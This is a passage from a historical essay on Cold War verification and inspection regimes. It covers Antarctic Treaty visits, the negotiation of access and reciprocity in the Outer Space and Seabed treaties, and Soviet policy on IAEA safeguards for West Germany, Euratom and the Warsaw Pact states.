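The visits are good evidence that the Soviet Union would honour an inspection clause it had signed, at least in Antarctica. They are weaker evidence that it was obeying the rest of the treaty, partly because surprise visits were difficult. The American observers had their own aircraft and ships, but at Vostok they slept in the Soviet station and could leave only when a plane did. Pilots also needed weather reports before they flew. During the Geophysical Year, according to Reynolds, a centre at McMurdo collected these reports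 by radio from all the stations and told pilots whether they could fly to places such as Mirny. A team that depended on such reports would find it hard to arrive unannounced.

Treaty governments were still discussing the problem half a century later. In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), Australia says that contacting a station first may be important for safety, while the United States wants to keep the option of giving no notice. France points out that countries without their own ships and aircraft may struggle to inspect at all. Britain accepts that inspectors should follow a station's safety rules, provided the rules do not restrict where inspectors can go.

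Coverage was also patchy. The 1964 group saw two Soviet stations, and years could pass before anyone came back. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* shows that after 1983 nobody inspected Molodezhnaya on the ground until some time after 2010. Even a short visit would probably have revealed a missile site or a large military base, because either would have needed extensive shipping and construction. A military experiment disguised as research on the upper atmosphere would have been easier to miss, especially if the observers could not read the files.

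An exchange scientist might have had a better chance of noticing a violation. Papers Past's *Antarctic co-operation* describes a group of Americans who flew to Vostok in a US Navy aircraft in the 1970s and were greeted by R. Johnson, an American who had been living at the station for a year. He was there to do research and had no duty to look for violations, but he had seen far more of daily life at Vostok than four observers could in one night.

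The clean reports also mostly confirmed what Washington already believed. The inspections did not test what would happen if an observer found something suspicious and the Soviet hosts refused to explain it.

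## Access to bases on the Moon and structures on the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty became a model for two other treaties that the Soviet Union signed, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971. Both restricted weapons in places that no state owned, but neither gave inspectors the right they had in Antarctica to enter any station at any time. The United States asked for that right in the space talks, but the Soviet Union weakened the proposal. When the Soviet Union asked for more access in the seabed talks, the United States refused.

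### Two drafts on the same day

President Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies on 7 May 1966. Both superpowers were preparing to land people on the Moon, and many governments wanted rules in place first. On 11 May Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, gave the Soviet mission a twelve-point outline. Andrei Gromyko, who had answered Baruch in 1946 and was now Soviet foreign minister, replied on 30 May with four principles. On 16 June both governments submitted complete drafts.

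Article 6 of the American *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (United Nations, 1966) would have made all areas of celestial bodies, including stations, equipment and space vehicles, "open at all times" to representatives of other states. It was based on the Antarctic rule, but it gave the right of access only to states that were themselves active on a celestial body. A country without a programme on the Moon could not have sent inspectors to an American base there, even if another country had offered to transport them.

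The Soviet draft had no article on access to stations. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), a law journal article by two NASA lawyers, compared the two texts and found that the Soviet draft promised only free access to all regions of celestial bodies. A visitor could have walked up to a Soviet base but would have had no right to go inside. This may not have been a deliberate refusal, because Moscow wrote its draft before seeing the American article on stations, and Goldberg's outline had also referred only to "areas".

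The drafts also differed in scope, with the American one covering only celestial bodies and the Soviet one all of outer space. When a 28-nation legal subcommittee began work in Geneva in July, several neutral and pro-Western delegations preferred the Soviet scope, and the United States accepted it. In return, Platon Morozov, the chief Soviet delegate, said he would consider American provisions missing from his own text, including the one on access. The Soviet Union therefore agreed to discuss lunar inspection partly in exchange for the broader scope it wanted.

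### The argument over visits

Morozov soon accepted the American article in principle, with amendments. He wanted to remove the words "at all times", make visits depend on reciprocity, and require the two governments to agree on the time of each visit. The United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) includes the Soviet wording of 29 July, which kept the conditions on reciprocity and timing.

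These changes would have altered the right itself, though Morozov described them as drafting changes that only clarified the text. If the host has to agree on the time, it can refuse a visit indefinitely by rejecting every date. On 3 August Goldberg objected that prior agreement implied "a sort of veto", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966). He had already pointed out that the Antarctic rule on which his article was based had caused no difficulties, and by then American observers had been to Vostok and Mirny.

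The Soviet delegation's main argument was that, for safety, the right of access should not be so absolute that a visit could endanger astronauts or interfere with a station's normal work. This was a reasonable concern. An unexpected visitor to an Antarctic station is mostly a nuisance, but people in a lunar base would depend on a sealed building and a limited supply of oxygen.

Several governments that usually sided with Washington accepted the point and tried to address it without giving the host a veto. Japan proposed keeping the words "at all times" but requiring visitors to take maximum precautions against disrupting a station. Italy would have allowed immediate access as long as the timing did not put lives or equipment at risk. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966) shows that Mexico suggested visitors announce the date and the installation they wanted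 to see. Its delegate did not want the treaty to depend on separate bilateral agreements that might take weeks to negotiate.

These proposals help show how much of the Soviet position was about safety. Goldberg said he could readily accept the Japanese idea if safety was the real objection. Morozov replied that the Americans had not suggested a practical way to apply free access to space vehicles, and continued to insist on agreed dates. The Mongolian delegate, who supported him, argued instead that states would keep jurisdiction over the objects they launched and so should have a say in when others could visit them. Safety was a good reason to require advance warning, but his argument would give states control over visitors, and it could apply just as well to a building on Earth.

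Even so, the safety argument was more than a Soviet excuse. Dembling and Arons quote Goldberg making it himself when he defended the finished treaty before the US Senate in 1967. He said that the Antarctic provisions were not entirely suitable for the Moon, where oxygen and life-support systems were critical and travel was difficult, and that the United States would not want a Soviet visit to endanger its astronauts. He added that for the foreseeable future it would be "immensely difficult" to do anything forbidden on the Moon without being detected.

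### What reciprocity meant

The word "reciprocity" caused more confusion than the timing of visits, because delegates could read it in at least three ways:

- A country that never asked to inspect anyone else's station might not have to admit visitors to its own.
- A country with no station on the Moon might have no right to visit one, since it had nothing to offer in return.
- A country with one station might be able to visit only one of another country's five.

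Dembling and Arons complain that the Soviet delegation said it supported open access but never adequately defined "reciprocity". Goldberg offered a narrower reading of the term. A state would have the right to visit another's stations even if the host had never asked to visit in return. But if that state had refused to admit the host's representatives, the host could refuse to admit its representatives too. On that reading, a Soviet refusal to admit Americans would release the United States from its duty to admit Soviet visitors, but Moscow could not avoid inspection by showing no interest in American bases.

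Goldberg said he could accept the word if everyone shared this interpretation. In September the United States introduced a new text that dropped "at all times", included reciprocity and required advance notice, but did not require the host to agree to the date. That text became the basis of Article XII of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), which opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October.

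The article opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". The representatives must give "reasonable advance notice" of a visit so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting normal operations. The final text dropped the American draft's requirement that a visiting state have its own activities on a celestial body, so on paper more countries could ask to visit.

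In most other ways the right is weaker than the one in Antarctica, where observers need not arrange visits in advance. Article XII sets no minimum or maximum period of notice, and it does not specify what happens if the consultations fail, what equipment visitors may bring or whether they may take samples. It uses the words "representatives" and "visit" but not "inspection".

The United States maintained that the notice requirement did not let a host veto a visit. The treaty's text supports this view, because it requires consultation but not consent. A host could still keep calling the proposed time unsafe, and nobody outside the station could easily check. The American delegation accepted that risk because it believed any attempt to use safety as an excuse would be obvious, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*. The same reasoning would apply to almost any on-site inspection.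 A refusal may be informative even though it doesn't show what the host is hiding.

The Outer Space Treaty also requires less disclosure before a visit than the Antarctic Treaty, under which governments must announce their stations and expeditions in advance. The American draft of the space treaty would have required a prompt report on the nature, conduct and location of all activities on celestial bodies, but the Soviet Union insisted that reporting should be voluntary. Under the compromise in Article XI, states agree to provide this information "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". A government planning a visit would therefore have a less reliable list of what it could visit.

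### What Moscow held out for

By September the Soviet delegation cared more about tracking stations than about visits to bases on the Moon. It wanted any country that let one state track spacecraft from its territory to offer other states the same opportunity. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), Morozov points out that the United States had tracking agreements with 23 countries and accuses it of trying to keep the Soviet Union out of them.

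Morozov was answering Goldberg, who had just objected that the proposal would put an open-ended obligation on countries that had no space programmes, while a state that refused to co-operate with anyone would owe nothing. Goldberg could not see why Moscow now treated the proposal as the key point of the treaty. The Soviet delegation would not formally adopt the access article or any other remaining article until the dispute was resolved, and for a time it seemed there might be no treaty.

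In the end Moscow settled for very little. Article X requires states to consider tracking requests "on a basis of equality", but the two countries involved still have to agree on the arrangements. Australia, for example, could refuse a Soviet request for a tracking station. The United States and the Soviet Union announced agreement on the whole treaty on 8 December 1966.

The dispute suggests that Moscow did not regard lunar inspection as a serious danger. If it had, it would probably have fought hardest over Article XII, but the Soviet delegation used the article to bargain for something more useful. It also gave up its demand for agreed dates without getting the tracking rights it wanted. The Soviet Union did not yet have a lunar base when it accepted these visits.

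The Soviet Union never built a lunar station. Between 1969 and 1972 the United States landed six crews on the Moon, while the Soviet Union landed only unmanned spacecraft. Article XII covered those spacecraft too, but American astronauts did not inspect them, and no Soviet cosmonaut was on the Moon to inspect anything American. No government has visited another's lunar station under the article.

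Remote observation would in any case have been more practical than landing inspectors. The Space Review describes a NASA assessment of how the agency might inspect lunar facilities. Its crews could reach only sites near the Moon's equator, where they could land within hundreds of feet of a target and travel up to half a mile from their spacecraft. Cameras in lunar orbit could photograph any spot on the surface and show details about a foot across. Inspectors could learn more by going inside a base, but the photographs would probably have revealed a large one without a landing.

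The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the visiting rule somewhat stronger. It lets each party check that others are complying and visit their lunar facilities, still after reasonable notice but without the condition of reciprocity. A party can also get help from other states or act through the United Nations. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States joined, so the stronger rule did not bind the two countries most likely to have lunar facilities.

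### No inspection in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. On celestial bodies, it also forbids military bases, installations, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon. Article XII provides for visits to facilities on celestial bodies, but no article lets anyone inspect a satellite in orbit.

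The danger was real. In the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). A weapon kept in orbit might also have been used against targets on the ground.

Inspectors could check a satellite for nuclear weapons before launch, or another spacecraft could examine it in orbit. In 1960 President Eisenhower had proposed that the United Nations verify all space launches. But when the two superpowers supported a UN resolution against orbital nuclear weapons in 1963, the Soviet Union agreed only on condition that nobody inspect payloads before launch, so the United States would have to rely on its national technical means.

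Inspection before launch would have brought foreigners onto Soviet soil and close to Soviet rockets. The rockets were sensitive because the technology that puts a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead to another continent.

The United States had its own reasons for avoiding inspection. In the 1966 talks neither government proposed access to spacecraft in orbit, and American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if such access became a requirement. Dembling and Arons note that both countries had already launched military satellites. The instructions were probably meant to protect the American ones, especially those that photographed the Soviet Union, because an inspector checking a satellite for a bomb could also have learned a great deal by examining its camera. Soviet secrecy therefore does not fully explain why the treaty included no right to inspect spacecraft in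 orbit.

The US government decided that it could do without one. The Space Review reconstructs the reasoning from internal documents. The government was very confident that it could detect launches and satellites in low orbits, but much less confident that it could tell what was inside them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether there were weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and a Defense Department memorandum of February 1967 said that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify.

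Johnson's officials answered that one hidden bomb would not change the military balance. A useful orbital force would need many weapons and a large supporting organisation, which would be very hard to hide. The officials therefore needed to detect only a programme large enough to matter, and to do so early enough to respond.

American officials also considered inspecting suspicious satellites without permission. Spacecraft in the Gemini programme had shown that they could meet another object in orbit. Government lawyers argued that looking at a satellite from nearby was not harmful interference, and that an orbiting bomb would not count as a peaceful activity protected by the treaty. NASA was less enthusiastic and warned that a satellite might contain booby traps. Unlike a visit to a lunar station, such an inspection would have taken place without the agreement or help of the satellite's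 owner.

The limits of Article IV became clear on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty came into force, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System. A missile would place a nuclear warhead on an orbital path over the southern hemisphere, then bring it down before it completed an orbit. The warhead could avoid the early-warning radars by approaching the United States from the south.

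McNamara said the tests did not break the treaty because they had carried no nuclear warhead and had not completed an orbit, and because the treaty did not ban the development of weapons. Some members of Congress disagreed, and State Department officials privately objected that the treaty did not mention full orbits. The Space Review attributes the administration's interpretation largely to its need for Soviet help in completing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had detected the tests, but inspectors could not have settled the argument over what "place in orbit" meant.

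Article IV still has no verification system. Interest in adding one has revived because of fears that Russia might put a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit, according to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). Areg Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed detecting such a weapon using protons already present in space, Universe Today reports. His method would give states another technical means of checking a satellite without boarding it.

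### The seabed drafts

The two governments reversed positions in the seabed negotiations. The Soviet Union submitted a draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 18 March 1969, and the United States submitted its own on 22 May. The Soviet draft had a wider ban and a stronger right of access than the American one.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Final treaty, 1971 |
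|---|---|---|---|
| What it banned | All military installations and objects, including nuclear weapons | Fixed nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms | Nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and facilities designed for them |
| Where the ban began | 12 miles from the coast | 3 miles from the coast | 12 miles from the coast |
| How others could check | All installations open to the other parties, on a basis of reciprocity | Observation without interference, followed by consultation | Observation and consultation, followed by inspection if the parties agreed |

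The Soviet clause closely followed Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, but it left out the requirement for advance notice and made verification the explicit purpose of the visits. Under the American draft, states could observe one another's seabed activities without interfering and would consult if they still had questions, but they had no right to enter or examine an installation. On the wording alone, the Soviet Union was asking for more access than the United States.

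American officials argued that the Moon was a poor model for the seabed. Nobody had jurisdiction on the Moon, whereas coastal states already had rights over the resources of their continental shelves. They also said that entering a structure under great water pressure could be dangerous. This was much like the safety argument Morozov had made in 1966, and it was just as reasonable.

But the United States also had equipment to protect. Its navy had laid networks of microphones on the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines. The Soviet draft would have banned such equipment beyond the 12-mile limit and opened seabed installations to Soviet visitors. The microphones were among the main American defences against submarines carrying nuclear missiles, so Washington was never likely to accept. The Soviet Union had less to lose on the seabed and would have gained a great deal if the Americans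 had removed their microphones.

It is therefore hard to know what Moscow would have done in practice. It may have been willing to open its own seabed installations, or it may have expected the United States to reject the whole draft. Because the United States refused, the Soviet government never had to show which. The draft is at least evidence that Moscow did not object to on-site inspection in principle. Like Washington, it was more willing to propose inspection where the other side had more to hide.

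### From observation to the Security Council

The two governments presented a joint draft in October 1969. It combined the narrower American ban on weapons of mass destruction with the 12-mile limit from the Soviet draft, and dropped the Soviet proposal for a right to enter installations. Canada and other coastal states complained that the verification provisions were too weak, especially for countries that could not search the deep ocean themselves. After several revisions, the treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and came into force in May 1972.

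Article III sets out what a government can do if it suspects a breach. Suppose a Canadian survey ship finds a large, unexplained structure 200 miles offshore:

1. Canada may observe the structure from outside, provided that it does not interfere with whatever is happening there. It does not need the owner's permission.
2. If Canada still has reasonable doubts and knows that the structure is Soviet, the two governments must consult. Other countries in the region can take part, as can any other party that asks.
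3. If consultation does not remove the doubts, Canada must notify all the other parties. Canada and the Soviet Union must then co-operate on any further checks they can agree on, which may include an inspection. Canada must send the other parties a report on the results.
4. If there is still a serious question about compliance, Canada may take the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

The third step is the closest the treaty comes to a challenge inspection, but it does not oblige the Soviet Union or any other owner to let anyone in, because the parties have to co-operate only on checks "as may be agreed". An owner that refused would have to explain its refusal to a larger group of governments, which might be embarrassing but would not give them access to the structure.

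The fourth step might not help either. The Soviet Union and the United States were both permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any action against themselves. Baruch had wanted to prevent such vetoes in 1946. A smaller country accused of a breach had no veto and would need a permanent member to protect it.

A separate procedure applies when a structure's owner is unknown. Canada would first have to ask countries in the region and any other party that might know about the structure. If no one could identify the owner, Canada could inspect the structure after inviting nearby states and other interested parties to join. This is the only case in which Article III allows an inspection without the owner's agreement.

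The article leaves the choice of equipment to the parties. A state can use its own ships, submarines and cameras, get help from another party or go through the United Nations. Canada and its supporters had wanted such help for countries with small navies, and the Moon Agreement later used almost the same wording. But even with borrowed equipment, a country could only look at a structure from outside unless its owner agreed to more.

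The Soviet Union gave up little. The treaty barred it from fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor, but neither superpower had much need to do so. Both already had missile submarines, which could move and were harder to find, and the treaty did not restrict them. The right to observe from outside also added little to what ships could already do on the high seas.

When the parties reviewed the treaty in 1977, they noted that no state had found it necessary to use the procedures for consultation, inspection or complaint. They reached the same conclusion in later reviews before the end of the Cold War. Navies did not have to announce that they were using Article III, so they may have looked at objects on the seabed many times, but there is no known case of anyone inspecting a Soviet seabed structure under the treaty.

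## Soviet support for nuclear safeguards on other states and on its allies

From the early 1970s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited nuclear plants in Eastern Europe under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Soviet diplomats had helped to write. Governments had set up the agency in Vienna in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and to check that countries did not turn it to military use. The Soviet Union opposed these checks in the agency's early years. By the end of 1966 it wanted the planned NPT to make them compulsory for every member without nuclear weapons, though it did not offer to admit inspectors to its own plants.

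### What a safeguards inspector does

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and they work much like a financial audit. A plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and its government reports the figures to Vienna. An inspector then visits the plant, compares its books with the reports, and counts or measures some of the material. The basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

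If a plant that processes plutonium starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 kilograms left. If the inspector finds only 107, the other three may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken them, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Power stations are easier to audit because their fuel comes in large assemblies that an inspector can count.

Seals and cameras help inspectors monitor a site between visits. An inspector can seal a container or the lid of a reactor, then check on the next visit whether anyone has broken the seal. A camera can record the pond where used fuel cools. Inspectors watch this fuel closely because it contains plutonium made in the reactor, which a country could extract and use in a bomb.

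Safeguards inspectors usually visit plants that the government has declared, on a routine schedule, for as long as the plants hold nuclear material. Inspections of declared plants are much less likely to find a secret one. The government can also reject a particular inspector, which the Antarctic Treaty does not allow.

### From opposition to support

The agency grew out of a proposal President Eisenhower made in December 1953. Soviet leaders were sceptical, but they joined the negotiations partly to keep the United States from dominating civilian nuclear energy worldwide. In May 1954 Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, warned that the plan might make more material available for weapons. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, finds it hard to tell whether Molotov was really worried or just trying to make the American plan less appealing.

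Despite this warning, the Soviet Union backed India and other developing countries when they opposed safeguards. The early system applied mainly to countries that received nuclear help and largely spared the suppliers.

The safeguards system was used very little at first. The IAEA's record of its 1962 General Conference shows one opponent complaining that the agency had adopted controls nobody needed. In three years the agency had helped to supply nuclear material or equipment only six times, and in three of those cases it had already released the countries from safeguards.

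Quester (1972), in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, writes that consistent Soviet opposition to safeguards ended in 1963. In June that year, the IAEA's board provisionally extended safeguards to reactors with a thermal power of 100 megawatts or more. Until then, safeguards had covered only smaller reactors, used mostly for research. The change mattered because a large reactor can produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year.

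When the General Conference met in September, the Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, said the new test-ban treaty had improved the atmosphere for the agency's work. He complained mostly about the agency's budget and its slow technical help. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963), it was the Egyptian delegate who spoke against the extension, arguing that it would create a false sense of security without limiting the major powers' ability to make nuclear weapons.

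The Soviet Union was slow to demand inspections. In 1965 it supported a revised set of IAEA safeguards, but its first draft of the NPT that September did not mention them. In March 1966 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said only that his government was willing to consider using IAEA safeguards. He wanted to settle the treaty's main prohibitions first, as he had in the test-ban talks of 1958.

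That September the Soviet delegate to the IAEA, I. D. Morokhov, supported extending safeguards to plants that reprocess used fuel, saying it was logical for safeguards to cover the whole fuel cycle. By then safeguards applied, or would soon apply, to 54 reactors in 23 countries. But Morokhov thought they could play only a supporting role, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the One Hundred and Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1967). He argued that only a treaty could close off both direct and indirect access to nuclear weapons.

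On 17 November 1966 the Soviet Union proposed that the treaty require IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. This was a much larger demand than any the agency had handled before. Under the earlier system, a country might have to open one reactor to inspectors because foreigners had supplied it. The Soviet proposal would make it open the rest too, including any it had built itself.

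### Why Moscow changed its mind

There are three common explanations for the change: China, West Germany and the fact that the Soviet Union itself would be exempt.

The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s without imposing strict controls. Quester thinks this help must have speeded up the Chinese bomb, although Moscow probably did not want China to have one. One theory is that the aid included a plant for enriching uranium, which makes it usable in some reactors and, if taken further, in bombs. Quester notes that refusing China outright would have done Moscow considerable harm in 1958, when it still hoped to hold the Communist alliance together. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

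But Potter finds that Soviet nuclear exports had been subject to strict rules since 1958. If the Chinese experience taught Moscow to be careful, it did so about five years before Moscow stopped opposing IAEA inspections. The open quarrel with China in 1963 may have mattered more to the timing, because it gave Soviet leaders less reason to avoid a policy that China would resent.

Nikita Khrushchev was clearly thinking about China that year. He was willing to accept a non-proliferation agreement that would have allowed a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, including West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, accused him of caring more about stopping a Chinese bomb than about keeping West Germans away from nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*. Polish and East German objections ended that attempt.

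In September 1966 Morokhov told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was the main Soviet worry. He said that if the United States could persuade West Germany to accept IAEA safeguards, the Soviet Union would have to get Eastern Europe to accept them too. Timerbaev (1999) describes the conversation in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, which draws on Soviet archives and his own part in the NPT talks.

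Soviet leaders also said this in private. A foreign-policy paper approved by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for an agreement to deny nuclear weapons in any form to West Germany and other non-nuclear countries. In March 1967 Leonid Brezhnev told Romania's leaders that the proposed treaty was aimed mainly at West Germany and the NATO countries. He was trying to win over a reluctant ally, so his remark alone would be weak evidence, but the Politburo paper supports it.

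Moscow also found West Germany a useful target for propaganda. Quester notes that accusing the West German government of wanting a bomb helped to justify the Communist regime in East Germany, and that the dispute over inspection gave Moscow a new way to make the accusation. But the United States also took the possibility of a West German bomb seriously, and in April 1966 its intelligence agencies completed an assessment of it, the Director of Central Intelligence's *West German Capabilities and Intentions to Produce and Deploy Nuclear Weapons* (1966).

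The Soviet exemption made the policy much easier for Moscow to accept. In December 1966 Seaborg told Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, that he thought Moscow would agree to compulsory safeguards if they did not apply inside the Soviet Union and if the treaty did not treat West European inspectors as equal to the IAEA's. But the exemption does not explain why Soviet policy changed. The Soviet Union supplied nuclear help rather than receiving it, so it had also been largely exempt from the earlier safeguards, yet it had opposed them.

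Quester also argues, against Western sceptics, that Moscow had something to lose by supporting the treaty. Soviet diplomats pressed Arab governments to sign even though Israel had not, and urged India and Japan to join despite the resentment this caused. If Moscow had only wanted to embarrass West Germany, it could have left this unpopular work to the Americans.

### The dispute over Euratom

The two conditions Seaborg described led to more than a year of argument, mostly about the second. In 1957 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed to form the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). It used its own inspectors to check plants in the member countries, partly to keep out foreigners who might steal industrial secrets. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy, told Seaborg in 1964 that France objected to IAEA inspectors because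 they could come from any country, including Russia.

The Soviet Union had campaigned against Euratom since before the organisation began work. In 1956 it warned that Euratom would let West Germany build its own atomic weapons, and proposed a body for all of Europe instead. Ten years later Morokhov claimed that Euratom's safeguards were helping to create a West German bomb.

The first American draft of the NPT, in August 1965, called for countries to cooperate in applying safeguards from the IAEA or an "equivalent" body, which meant Euratom. The Soviet delegation called this self-inspection. Euratom's inspectors did not work for any one member government, so West Germany would not have been inspecting itself. But all six Euratom members belonged to NATO, so Moscow would have had to trust its opponents to inspect their own ally.

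American officials understood the objection. William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told President Johnson that Moscow could not accept American allies inspecting one another. Another American official warned that other groups of countries would want the same privilege, and imagined a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". Quester doubts that Americans would have liked a Warsaw Pact agency that inspected only its own members.

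West Germany took almost the opposite position. In February 1967 its disarmament negotiator, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, wanted the treaty to have no article on safeguards if possible. If it had to include one, he wanted the same checks for the nuclear powers' civilian plants, a continuing role for Euratom, and fewer visits by inspectors, with automatic instruments at key points doing some of their work.

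That March the United States suggested a transition in which Euratom would continue its inspections while the IAEA checked whether they were effective. If the two agencies had not agreed on a permanent system after three years, IAEA safeguards would apply. The West German government rejected the idea, although its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, found it acceptable. Soviet negotiators wanted the IAEA's safeguards to take effect sooner.

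The solution came from a treaty that Latin American countries had just signed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. It let them make safeguards agreements with the IAEA either separately or together. A member of the Soviet delegation suggested using the same idea for Euratom, and Timerbaev then proposed it to the American negotiator George Bunn on a mountain railway above Lake Geneva. If the NPT let countries negotiate with the IAEA together, it would not have to mention Euratom, because Euratom's members could negotiate through Euratom.

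The two governments took several more months to agree. By September the delegations in Geneva had a joint text, which they sent to Moscow as Foster's plan and to Washington as the plan of the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin. They hoped each government would accept the text more easily if it seemed to be a concession from the other side. The trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the text with Gromyko. The ambassador called it the Roshchin plan and Gromyko called it the Foster plan, which caused much confusion in Washington.

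The Americans revised the text in November to satisfy their allies, removing safeguards on nuclear installations and keeping only those on nuclear material. The Soviet delegation objected but eventually gave way, because inspectors would still have to enter a reactor to check the fuel inside it. The two governments presented a complete treaty with the new article on 18 January 1968.

Article III requires each non-nuclear member to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA, negotiated "either individually or together with other States". The safeguards cover nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear work. They must not hamper economic or technological development. Industrial countries wanted this condition because they feared commercial spying. The treaty also allows countries to use nuclear material in submarine engines without safeguards, since the material would not be in an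 explosive.

The Soviet Union did not get all it wanted, because Euratom kept its inspectors and the details were left for later talks. But Soviet officials thought the IAEA could check Euratom's reports and carry out its own inspections. Moscow had earlier called Euratom a cover for West German weapons, but it now relied partly on Euratom's members to prevent them. Soviet officials expected France, Belgium and the Netherlands to watch West Germany carefully, since none of them wanted it to have a bomb.

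West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 but did not ratify it until May 1975. The IAEA began applying the new safeguards in Euratom countries only in 1978, according to Timerbaev, ten years after the text of Article III was settled.

### Inspectors in the Warsaw Pact

Soviet allies had offered to admit inspectors well before the treaty was finished. At the IAEA conference in September 1966, Czechoslovakia said it would put its nuclear plants under safeguards if West Germany did the same. Poland also made an offer. Morokhov welcomed both and called on Western governments to respond by opening plants in the NATO countries that had no nuclear weapons, especially West Germany. The proposed exchange covered plants in both alliances but none in the Soviet Union or the United States.

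The allies did not wait for West Germany. The NPT came into force in March 1970, and that year Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland told the agency that they were ready to negotiate safeguards agreements (IAEA, *Declarations received from Bulgaria, the Czechoslovak Socialist Republic, Hungary and Poland*). By the end of 1972, these four countries, East Germany and Romania all had agreements in force. Albania, which had left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and sided with China, refused to sign the NPT.

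Eastern Europe therefore came under NPT safeguards several years before West Germany did. The allies dropped the condition that Czechoslovakia had set in 1966, although West Germany's signing of the treaty in 1969 had given them some reassurance.

The risk to Moscow was small because it already controlled the most dangerous part of its allies' nuclear work. It supplied the fuel for their power reactors and generally wanted it back after use, usually once it had spent about two years in cooling ponds at the power station. Any plutonium in the fuel therefore left the country before anyone there could separate it. Quester, writing in 1972, expected Moscow to discourage or forbid its allies from building reprocessing plants, and to store their plutonium in the Soviet Union until they could use it in civilian reactors. He also expected it not to let Poland or Bulgaria build nuclear-powered warships,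 which would have kept them from using the exception for submarine fuel.

An IAEA inspector in Czechoslovakia would therefore mostly have been checking material that the Soviet Union had supplied and expected to get back. Moscow learned little from the visits, but they gave Western governments some independent evidence and allowed Moscow to argue that West Germany should accept the same checks. Quester thinks that accepting inspectors was still a real concession for Communist governments in Eastern Europe, which were sensitive about outsiders.

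Of the Soviet allies, Romania objected most. In March 1967 its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his premier, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, argued for two days with Brezhnev and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. The draft treaty had no article on safeguards yet, and Ceaușescu said the omission gave the Americans a "blank check" to interfere in other countries' peaceful nuclear work. He and Maurer wanted the nuclear powers to promise disarmament, and they disliked a treaty that put some Communist countries in an unequal position. When the Soviet leaders warned that nuclear weapons would spread without a treaty, Maurer replied, "At least our hands will not be tied."

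A year later, when the draft included Article III, Ceaușescu asked for safeguards to apply only to work connected with making nuclear weapons. This would have defeated their purpose, because a country without nuclear weapons was unlikely to declare such work, and inspectors had to examine its peaceful plants to see whether it was secretly diverting material from them. Brezhnev and Kosygin refused to reopen the text.

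Romania nevertheless signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in July 1968. Quester suspects that Moscow had warned Ceaușescu to show his independence on a less sensitive subject. The Wilson Center finds that the Soviet Union generally consulted its allies much less during the talks than the United States consulted its own.

The other allies seem to have found the policy easier to accept, at least after Moscow decided to oppose the NATO fleet. The Wilson Center's *Czechoslovakia in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament* reports that in November 1967 the Czechoslovak delegation's instructions still stressed keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany. It is hard to know what officials in these countries would have said if they had been free to disagree, but their common fear of West Germany makes it plausible that their support was sincere.

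### Safeguards on Soviet exports

The NPT also required the Soviet Union to demand IAEA safeguards on nuclear material and specialised equipment that it supplied to any country without nuclear weapons, even one that had not joined the treaty. Cuba, for example, refused to sign the NPT but made safeguards agreements with the IAEA in 1980 for a power plant and a research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union.

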